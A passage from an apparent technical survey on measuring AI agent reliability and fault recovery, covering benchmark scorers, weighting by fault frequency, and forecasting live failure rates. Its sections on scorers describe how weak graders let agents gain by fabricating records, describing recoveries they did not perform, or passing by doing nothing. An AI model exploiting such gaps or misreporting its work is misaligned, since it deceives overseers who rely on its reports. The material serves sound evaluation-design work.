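| Only A succeeds, so A wins | 18% | 18% |
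| Only B succeeds, so B wins | 8% | 8% |
| Both succeed, a tie | 72% | 2% |
| Both fail, a tie | 2% | 72% |

In both systems, A wins 18% of the time, B wins 8%, and they tie 74%. Someone who records only winners and ties can't tell the systems apart.

More attempts don't help. Let *Y*₁ be 1 if A succeeds in a round and 0 if it fails, and let *Y*₂ be the same for B, with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. The leader after any number of rounds depends only on the sum of *Y*₁ − *Y*₂ over those rounds.

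Now construct a second pair of actions with results *X*₁ = 1 − *Y*₂ and *X*₂ = 1 − *Y*₁. The first succeeds whenever B failed, so its success rate is 1 − *p*₂. The second succeeds whenever A failed, so its rate is 1 − *p*₁. In every round,

*X*₁ − *X*₂ = (1 − *Y*₂) − (1 − *Y*₁) = *Y*₁ − *Y*₂.

The two pairs therefore have the same leader, or the same tie, after every round. If the first pair has rates of (0.9, 0.8), the second has rates of (0.2, 0.1). No calculation based only on the winners can distinguish the two pairs, however many rounds there are.

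We can calculate the gap between the two actions' success rates, *d*, from the winners: 18% − 8% = 10 percentage points. To find the separate rates, *m* + *d*/2 and *m* − *d*/2, we also need their average, *m*. An average of 85% gives rates of 90% and 80%, and an average of 15% gives 20% and 10%.

Xu and colleagues propose reporting four quantities together, all of which testers can compute from data they already have:

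- Set agreement.
- The share of comparisons in which every action failed on both sides.
- Held-out success, which is how often the chosen action succeeds in attempts that played no part in choosing it.
- Pooled success, which is the average success rate of all the actions.

#### How common the measure is

Xu and colleagues call set agreement widely used and cite two benchmarks, Recovery-Bench and ToolMaze, but neither uses it to measure recovery. Zhu and colleagues report task success, recovery rate and recovery cost for ToolMaze. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) ranks models by the share of tasks they complete from a failed state. The criticism of set agreement therefore doesn't undermine either benchmark's published results, and the claim that the measure is widely used has little support.

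Letta, a company that develops agents, reports Recovery-Bench results in which models completed an average of 26.3% of tasks from a fresh start and 11.2% from a state in which a weaker agent had failed. The second test includes only tasks that the weaker agent failed, which are probably harder than average, so some of the drop may come from task difficulty rather than poor recovery. Running the same selected tasks from a fresh start would separate the two effects.

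The proof does apply to any report that gives only a ranking. If the tester of the policy assistant wrote only that error notes beat the monitor on three of four faults, the personnel department wouldn't know whether either version usually recovers, so the report has to include the success rates too.

### When the surrounding software does the recovering

In ComtradeBench's original setup, ordinary software retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result, so the model made almost no decisions that the faults could affect. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 points out of 100, and a script without any language model scored 96.8. Zhang and colleagues later tested seven models with this setup, and all seven submitted identical data.

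They then let the models make these decisions and compared the submitted records with the true ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average scores of eight models ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0 for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. The new score still didn't measure recovery alone, because Llama could fetch many of the rows in an easier setup but submitted an empty result when it had to write out the records itself.

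The original score measured the whole system reasonably well, but it did not show which model recovered better. The same problem could arise with the policy assistant, whose client library may retry a timeout before the model receives anything. The tester can check by replacing the model with a script that makes a fixed sequence of calls and inserts the results into a template. If the script recovers about as often as the model, the score mainly measures the retry software.

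### Scorers that accept bad results

The second flaw in ComtradeBench's original scorer was that it never compared the submitted records with the true ones. It checked their format, whether their number matched the agent's own count, and whether the agent had logged a retry. Zhang and colleagues gave it a correct set of records and a completely invented one, and both scored 0.987 out of 1. An empty submission with a tidy log scored 0.648. Correct records with a contradictory report scored about 0.4 lower. An agent could therefore gain more by describing a recovery well than by carrying one out.

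τ-bench's scorer checks the final state of the database and, for some tasks, required text in the answer. It gave zero to a run with a corrupted database entry and to one with a wrong answer. But some tasks require no change, for example because company policy forbids the cancellation that a customer wants. An agent that does nothing can pass these. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such an agent scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. A real agent with 50% on the airline tasks would be only 12 points better than one that never acts.

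He and colleagues use the same two sets of tasks, but they measure adoption from the logs, so the flaw probably affects only which cases pass their clean screening. The flaw is more serious in tests where the right response to a fault is to stop. If an employee isn't allowed to see a record, an assistant that crashes leaves the database in the same state as one that correctly refuses, so the scorer has to check that the assistant told the employee why it refused.

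Several recent benchmarks test their scorers before using them. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) graded 580 programming tasks twice, once with a known solution and once with no change to the code. The scorer accepted all 580 solutions and one of the unchanged programs, and the researchers removed that task. They note that this check tests only the scorer, so it would miss a problem such as the agent working with a different version of Python. In *MultiVerse* (2026), an agent that made no tool calls and sent one fixed reply passed none of 397 tasks.

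This kind of validation sometimes reveals a weak scorer. *AfterVibe* (2026) took tasks whose correct code passed every check and ran the same checks on other code. One set of tests passed 58% of programs from before the change and 51% of programs with the wrong code. Many of these tests checked only basic things, such as whether the program could be built.

A scorer can also be too strict. One that compares every step with a single stored solution would reject a valid workaround for a fault, which an agent may find even if the test's developers didn't expect it. *MAC-Bench* (2026) therefore tests its scorers with permitted alternatives as well as the reference solutions.

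LLM judges should be tested the same way. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which covers financial spreadsheets, has a clean and a deliberately flawed example for each of 109 criteria. The judge graded each example three times. It was wrong in 1 of 327 verdicts on clean examples and missed the flaw in 11 of 327 on flawed ones. The flaws were unambiguous, so the judge may miss subtler flaws in real work more often.

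The examples used to test a scorer should include answers that contradict themselves. *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories* (2026) includes answers that assert both the right value and a wrong one, in either order, and requires scorers to reject them. A scorer that only compared answers with a stored reference accepted 120 of 480 answers that it should have rejected. For the policy assistant, a scorer must reject "You can carry over five days" followed by "You can carry over eight", even though one of the numbers is right.

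### Testing the policy assistant's scorer

Suppose an employee asks the example policy assistant to book Friday off. The staff database saves the booking, but the confirmation gets lost. The tester writes several possible runs by hand and decides how the scorer should grade each one.

| Constructed run | Bookings for Friday | Final message | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known good: rereads the record | One | "Friday is booked." | Correct |
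| Valid alternative: repeats the call with the same idempotency key | One | "Friday is booked." | Correct |
| Honest report | One | "I couldn't confirm the booking. Please check your leave record." | Honest failure |
| Do-nothing: stops after the timeout | One | None | Failure without a report |
| Known bad: books twice | Two | "Friday is booked." | Failure with a duplicate |
| Known bad: false report | One | "Friday isn't booked." | Fabrication |

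The do-nothing run leaves the database in the right state because the first attempt had already succeeded, so a scorer that checks only the database would count it as a recovery. Checking only the message would let the run with two bookings pass. The tester also needs a version in which the first booking never reached the database. In that version, saying "Friday is booked" without trying again is a fabrication, although the same words were correct in the original version.

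The scorer should work out the expected result from the original data and the company's rules, then compare it with the final record. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) does this and never uses the agent's statements to determine the expected result. The scorer should still check the agent's message against the final record.

The procedure for the whole test is as follows:

1. Write a set of runs like these for every fault. Someone who hasn't seen the scorer's verdicts should decide the right ones.
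2. Pass them through the software that grades the real runs, in the same format. If an LLM judge is involved, mix them with real runs and grade each one several times.
3. Check the order of the scores. Zhang and colleagues' rule is that a correct result must score strictly higher than every worse one, so a tie between a correct and an invented result is a defect. For the policy assistant, an honest report must also score higher than silence or a fabrication.
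4. Add runs in which the fault never occurred or changed nothing, and check that the scorer leaves them out of the recovery rate.
5. Add a run in which the assistant makes a false statement and later corrects it. The scorer should record the error and the correction separately.
6. Run three simple programs through the complete test: one that does nothing, one that always says it can't help, and one that retries every failed call. Report their scores beside the assistant's.
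7. Correct the scorer and repeat all the checks, including those it passed before. If someone later finds a real run with the wrong grade, add it to the set.

The number of bad examples limits what the check can prove. If the scorer rejects all 30 bad runs, it could still accept up to about 10% of similar runs, by the rule of three, so people should keep reviewing a sample of the runs that pass.

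## Estimating reliability in use from injected-fault results

Once the scorer works, the tester can report how often the hypothetical policy assistant gives an acceptable result under each fault. The personnel department wants to know what share of employees' requests the assistant will handle acceptably next month. That share also depends on how often each fault occurs.

### Weighting each result by its frequency

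Let *p*ᵢ be the share of requests that arrive under condition *i*, and *a*ᵢ the share of those requests with an acceptable result. "No fault" is one of the conditions, and each request belongs to exactly one. The reliability *R* for a single request is then

*R* = *p*₁*a*₁ + *p*₂*a*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*a*ₙ

For the invented assistant, the figures might be:

| Condition | Share of requests | Acceptable results | Product | Failures per 10,000 requests |
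|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 97% | 95% | 92.15% | 485 |
| Outdated document | 2% | 60% | 1.20% | 80 |
| Missing evidence | 0.8% | 87.5% | 0.70% | 10 |
| Timeout | 0.2% | 98% | 0.196% | 0.4 |
| Total | 100% | | 94.2% | 575 |

The plain average of the three fault scores is 81.8%. It gives timeouts the same weight as outdated documents, which are ten times as common, and leaves out the 97% of requests without a fault. If outdated documents rise to 6% of requests and fault-free requests fall to 93%, the total drops to 92.8%, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

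The total also depends on what counts as acceptable. The 87.5% comes from the round in which the tester withheld all the evidence. It counts honest failures as acceptable and excludes only the 20 of 160 answers that the assistant fabricated. If only the 96 correct answers count, that score falls to 60% and the total to 94.0%. The definition can matter much more when failures are common. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), which predicts incidents by multiplying a failure rate by the number of requests, found that the gap between two models changed with the definition. One model produced gibberish in 6.1% of its responses and the other almost never did, so counting gibberish as a failure raised mainly the first model's failure rate.

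Engineers call the set of frequencies an operational profile. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) argues that reliability is therefore a property of a system and its users together. Two departments could use the same assistant and see different failure rates because they ask about different documents.

The number of faults in a system is also a poor guide to its reliability. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

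Without injection, a tester would need about 500 requests to see one timeout. Fault injection makes such rare conditions common enough to measure, and the weights then adjust the results to reflect how often each condition occurs in real use. Statisticians call this approach importance sampling. It works only if the tester knows the real frequencies and the injected conditions behave like the real ones.

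The 95% for fault-free requests needs the most care, because a one-point error in it moves the total by almost one point. It has to come from a sample of employees' ordinary requests, not from the 160 test questions, which the tester chose because the assistant answers them reliably. The three fault scores come from those 160 questions, so they are probably a little too high, but multiplying each by 0.95 would lower the total by only 0.1 points.

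### Estimating how often each condition occurs

Timeouts leave an error in the log, so the tester can count them. Outdated documents and missing evidence usually don't, so someone has to estimate how often they occur by taking a random sample of live requests and comparing the text the model received with the current documents.

The share of requests that retrieve an outdated document can also be estimated from the company's records. If 10% of requests rely on the leave policy, and the index holds last year's version for 73 days a year, about 2% of requests retrieve the outdated version. But that version gives the wrong answer to only some questions about leave. If the 60% score comes only from questions whose answers changed, the 2% must also be limited to such questions.

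Frequencies estimated from small samples are very uncertain. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) estimates them from a usage log with the imprecise Dirichlet model, which gives a range instead of relying on a single prior guess. If *m* of *M* logged requests fall under a condition, the condition's expected frequency lies between *m*/(*M* + *s*) and (*m* + *s*)/(*M* + *s*), where *s* is the weight given to prior beliefs. With *s* = 2, two cases in 100 requests give a range of 2.0% to 3.9%, and 200 cases in 10,000 give 2.00% to 2.02%. This range covers only the uncertainty about the prior guess. Sampling error adds more uncertainty, and the Wilson interval for two cases in 100 requests is 0.6% to 7.0%.

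Many studies have no usage log. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) simulates an operational profile by assigning weights to four public benchmarks, and leaves the estimation of real profiles to future work. Its reliability figures therefore apply to that weighted mix of benchmarks rather than to any group of users.

The formula also leaves out faults that nobody listed. These faults have already lowered the 95% if that figure comes from live requests, but they are missing from the total if it comes from the test environment. Suppose 1% of requests meet an unlisted fault and the other 99% keep the proportions in the table. The total then ranges from 93.3% if the assistant fails on all of the 1% to 94.3% if it handles them all. The tester can only guess at the 1%, because a log review finds only the problems that reviewers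 recognise.

### Whether injected faults resemble natural ones

The formula assumes that a score from injected faults also holds when the same kind of fault occurs naturally. The best available test of this assumption measures how well agents find faults, not how well they recover from them. It uses Claude Code and Codex, the two coding agents that Naveed and colleagues compared with RAGLog. The table shows the share of faulty stages that each agent found in runs with injected faults and in natural runs.

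| Faulty stage | Claude Code, injected runs | Claude Code, natural runs | Codex, injected runs | Codex, natural runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | 79% | 21% | 82% | 2% |
| Embedder | 89% | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Retriever | 42% | 65% | 66% | 69% |
| Reranker | 67% | 50% | 61% | 42% |
| Generator | 41% | 36% | 38% | 25% |
| All stages | 69% | 46% | 74% | 40% |

Part of the gap comes from the mix of faults. Embedder faults were the easiest injected faults to find, and they made up 159 of the 419 faults in the injected runs but only 10 of the 670 in the natural runs. Weighting each agent's injected results by the natural mix gives 47% for Claude Code and 53% for Codex.

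For Claude Code, the weighted figure almost matches the result on natural faults, but only because two errors cancel out. It was far better at finding injected rewriter faults than natural ones, and worse at finding injected retriever faults than natural ones. For Codex, the two figures still differ by 13 points. Naveed and colleagues suggest that some injected changes, such as a wrong year or a query cut in half, are easier to spot in a log. Weighting corrects for the mix of fault types, but not for differences in difficulty between injected and natural faults of the same type.

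The same problem affects fault seeding, a method from the 1970s for estimating how many faults remain in a program. Someone plants known faults, and testers search for faults without knowing which ones are planted. If they find a share *q* of the planted faults and *n* real faults, they estimate the total number of real faults as *n*/*q*. The method assumes that planted and real faults are equally hard to find.

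Claude Code found about 308 of the 670 natural faults. Dividing 308 by its 69% success rate on injected runs gives an estimate of about 447 natural faults, which is a third too low. The same calculation for Codex gives about 362. The figure of 670 comes from LLM judges and isn't exact, but an error in it can't explain why the two agents' estimates differ so much when both read the same logs.

Older research on program code gives mixed support for using artificial faults. In *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection*, Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues (2013) ran more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems. Existing regression tests consistently caught up to 72% of the injected bugs, so those bugs poorly represent the ones that survive testing and reach users. For the policy assistant, the equivalent would be a fault so obvious that the company's ordinary checks would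 catch it before any employee saw an answer.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) found more favourable results in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* A mutant is a copy of a program with one small artificial change, such as "less than" in place of "greater than". The study used 357 real bugs from five open-source programs, and test suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more of these bugs. Common kinds of mutant were a good substitute in this sense for 73% of the real bugs. So artificial faults can help to compare two test suites, but they don't show how many real bugs either would miss.

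Neither study involved language models or faulty documents. The tester of the policy assistant can check whether the injected faults are representative by collecting live requests affected by natural faults and grading the answers. If the assistant acceptably handled only 40% of natural cases with an outdated document, instead of the 60% in the test, the total would fall from 94.2% to 93.8%. The tester should then look for what made the natural cases harder, such as an old policy with no date.

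### Measuring reliability without fault frequencies

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) doubt that an operational profile exists for AI agents. They argue that an agent may meet any web page, tool or instruction, so there is no fixed set of requests to average over. They instead measure twelve properties, grouped into four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
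|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task agree | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Whether success survives changed conditions | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often and how badly the agent breaks rules | Compliance, severity of harm |

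An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. Discrimination is its ability to state higher confidence on tasks it solves than on tasks it fails. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. The overall score averages the first three dimensions and keeps safety separate, because an average could hide a rare but severe failure.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026 on 165 general research questions from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each model did every task five times. Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

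Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* measures robustness to tool faults by dividing an agent's success rate with faults by its success rate without them. An agent that seldom succeeds can therefore still get a perfect score. Of the 15 agents, 12 score at least 0.95 out of 1, and one of those 12 scores 1.00 but solves only 16.7% of its tasks.

The fault test was also mild. The injector selects 20% of calls, but according to the published pseudocode it retries each one up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only 10.5% of the selected calls (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) therefore fail, or about 2.1% of all calls. Nine out of ten of those faults are explicit, such as timeouts and server errors. Rabanser and colleagues chose these proportions rather than deriving them from incident data. The high scores are therefore weak evidence about silent faults, which did the most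 damage in the experiments by Kaynar and colleagues.

A review of an earlier version of the paper on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, strongly recommends the work but objects to the equal weights, because a bank and a research assistant have different priorities. It also notes that the confidence scores come from the agents themselves and that the harm scores depend on an LLM judge of unknown reliability. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adopts the four dimensions and adds recoverability and governability for systems that change their surroundings or keep a memory. Recoverability matters for the policy assistant because it can book leave and store wrong answers in its cache.

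Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model capable enough never to fail would be reliable, but no current model comes close to that on realistic tasks. Two models with the same accuracy can also differ in how predictable their failures are. Users can learn to avoid the tasks that a model always fails, but they can't anticipate failures that occur at random.

Zhao disagrees with them and thinks the classical definition of an operational profile still applies to LLMs if the tester specifies the users and conditions. Which view fits better depends on the system. Employees ask the policy assistant about a limited set of documents, and the company can log their requests, so the weighted formula is workable. For an agent that browses the open web, any list of conditions would leave out much of what it encounters.

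### The chance of success in every run

Pass^k is the chance that a task succeeds in all *k* runs, averaged over tasks. It shows whether someone can rely on a system repeatedly, which an average success rate doesn't. If the runs are independent, a task that succeeds with probability *p* each time has a *p*^*k* chance of succeeding in all *k*.

Suppose two assistants each answer 90% of questions correctly on average. The first always answers the same 90 of 100 questions correctly and fails the other ten, while the second has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly. If each question is run five times, the first assistant answers 90% of the questions correctly in all five runs, but the second does so for only about 59% (0.9⁵).

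Rabanser and colleagues use a slightly different measure, outcome consistency, which is (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the success rate. Over five runs, five successes score 1 and four score 0.36. No successes also score 1 because the outcome is the same every time, so a high score can come from consistent failure. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, and Princeton University corrected it after readers noticed the mistake.

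Employees usually ask different questions rather than the same one five times. If failures were independent, a reliability of 94.2% per request would mean that five requests all succeed 74% of the time and 20 requests 31% of the time. Real failures cluster. While last year's leave policy is in the index, an employee who asks several questions about leave may get several wrong answers, while a colleague who asks about equipment is unaffected. For the same average failure rate, clustering means that fewer employees experience failures, but those who do experience more of them.

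### Checking the estimate against live use

The first check is to replay known incidents. The tester restores the documents, index and staff data to their state at the time of the incident, asks the original question several times, and checks whether the same kind of failure recurs. The tester then injects the matching fault from the test list into a healthy copy of the system. If the replay produces a wrong answer but the copy with the injected fault reports that it can't answer, the injected fault leaves out something that mattered in the real incident.

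The second check compares predicted failure rates with observed ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI for unwanted behaviour rather than injected faults, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They removed the last reply from real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had a new model write a replacement. They used the rate of each behaviour in the new replies as the forecast, then measured the real rate after release with the same graders. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

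Across 60 comparisons, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some behaviours are far more common than others and even a rough forecast would rank them correctly. For GPT-5.4, assuming that the previous model's rates would continue did about as well overall as the simulation. Among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation beat that assumption in 8 of 11 categories.

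The worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for a behaviour that then occurred 35.2 times per 100,000, about 21 times as often. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For the policy assistant, this is a reason to make the staging copy's tools and data as realistic as possible before refining the fault list.

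The tester of the policy assistant records the 94.2% forecast and the score for each condition before release. Suppose the personnel department later grades 400 random live requests and finds 368 acceptable, or 92%. The Wilson interval runs from 88.9% to 94.3%, so the sample doesn't rule out the forecast.

It hardly tests the fault scores either. Even if the assistant failed on every request with a fault, the forecast would be about 92%, because 97% of requests have none. The tester therefore has to check each condition separately, by searching the logs for requests that involved an outdated document or a timeout and grading enough of them. This sample will under-represent faults that leave no trace in the logs, so the tester should also grade some requests chosen at random.

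The third check is a limited live trial, often called a canary release. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending 5% to 10% of traffic to a new version, watching response times, errors and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours, and restoring the old version if results get worse. If the policy assistant receives 1,000 requests a day, a 10% trial over two days covers 200. About four of them would meet an outdated document, one or two would lack evidence, and probably none would time out. This trial can catch a badly broken release, but it is too short to measure rare faults.

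The forecast also goes out of date. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more from week to week within a release than between successive releases, although changes to the instructions OpenAI gives the model may explain part of this. The company should re-estimate the frequencies from recent requests about once a month, and repeat the fault tests when the model, the prompts or the way it stores documents changes.
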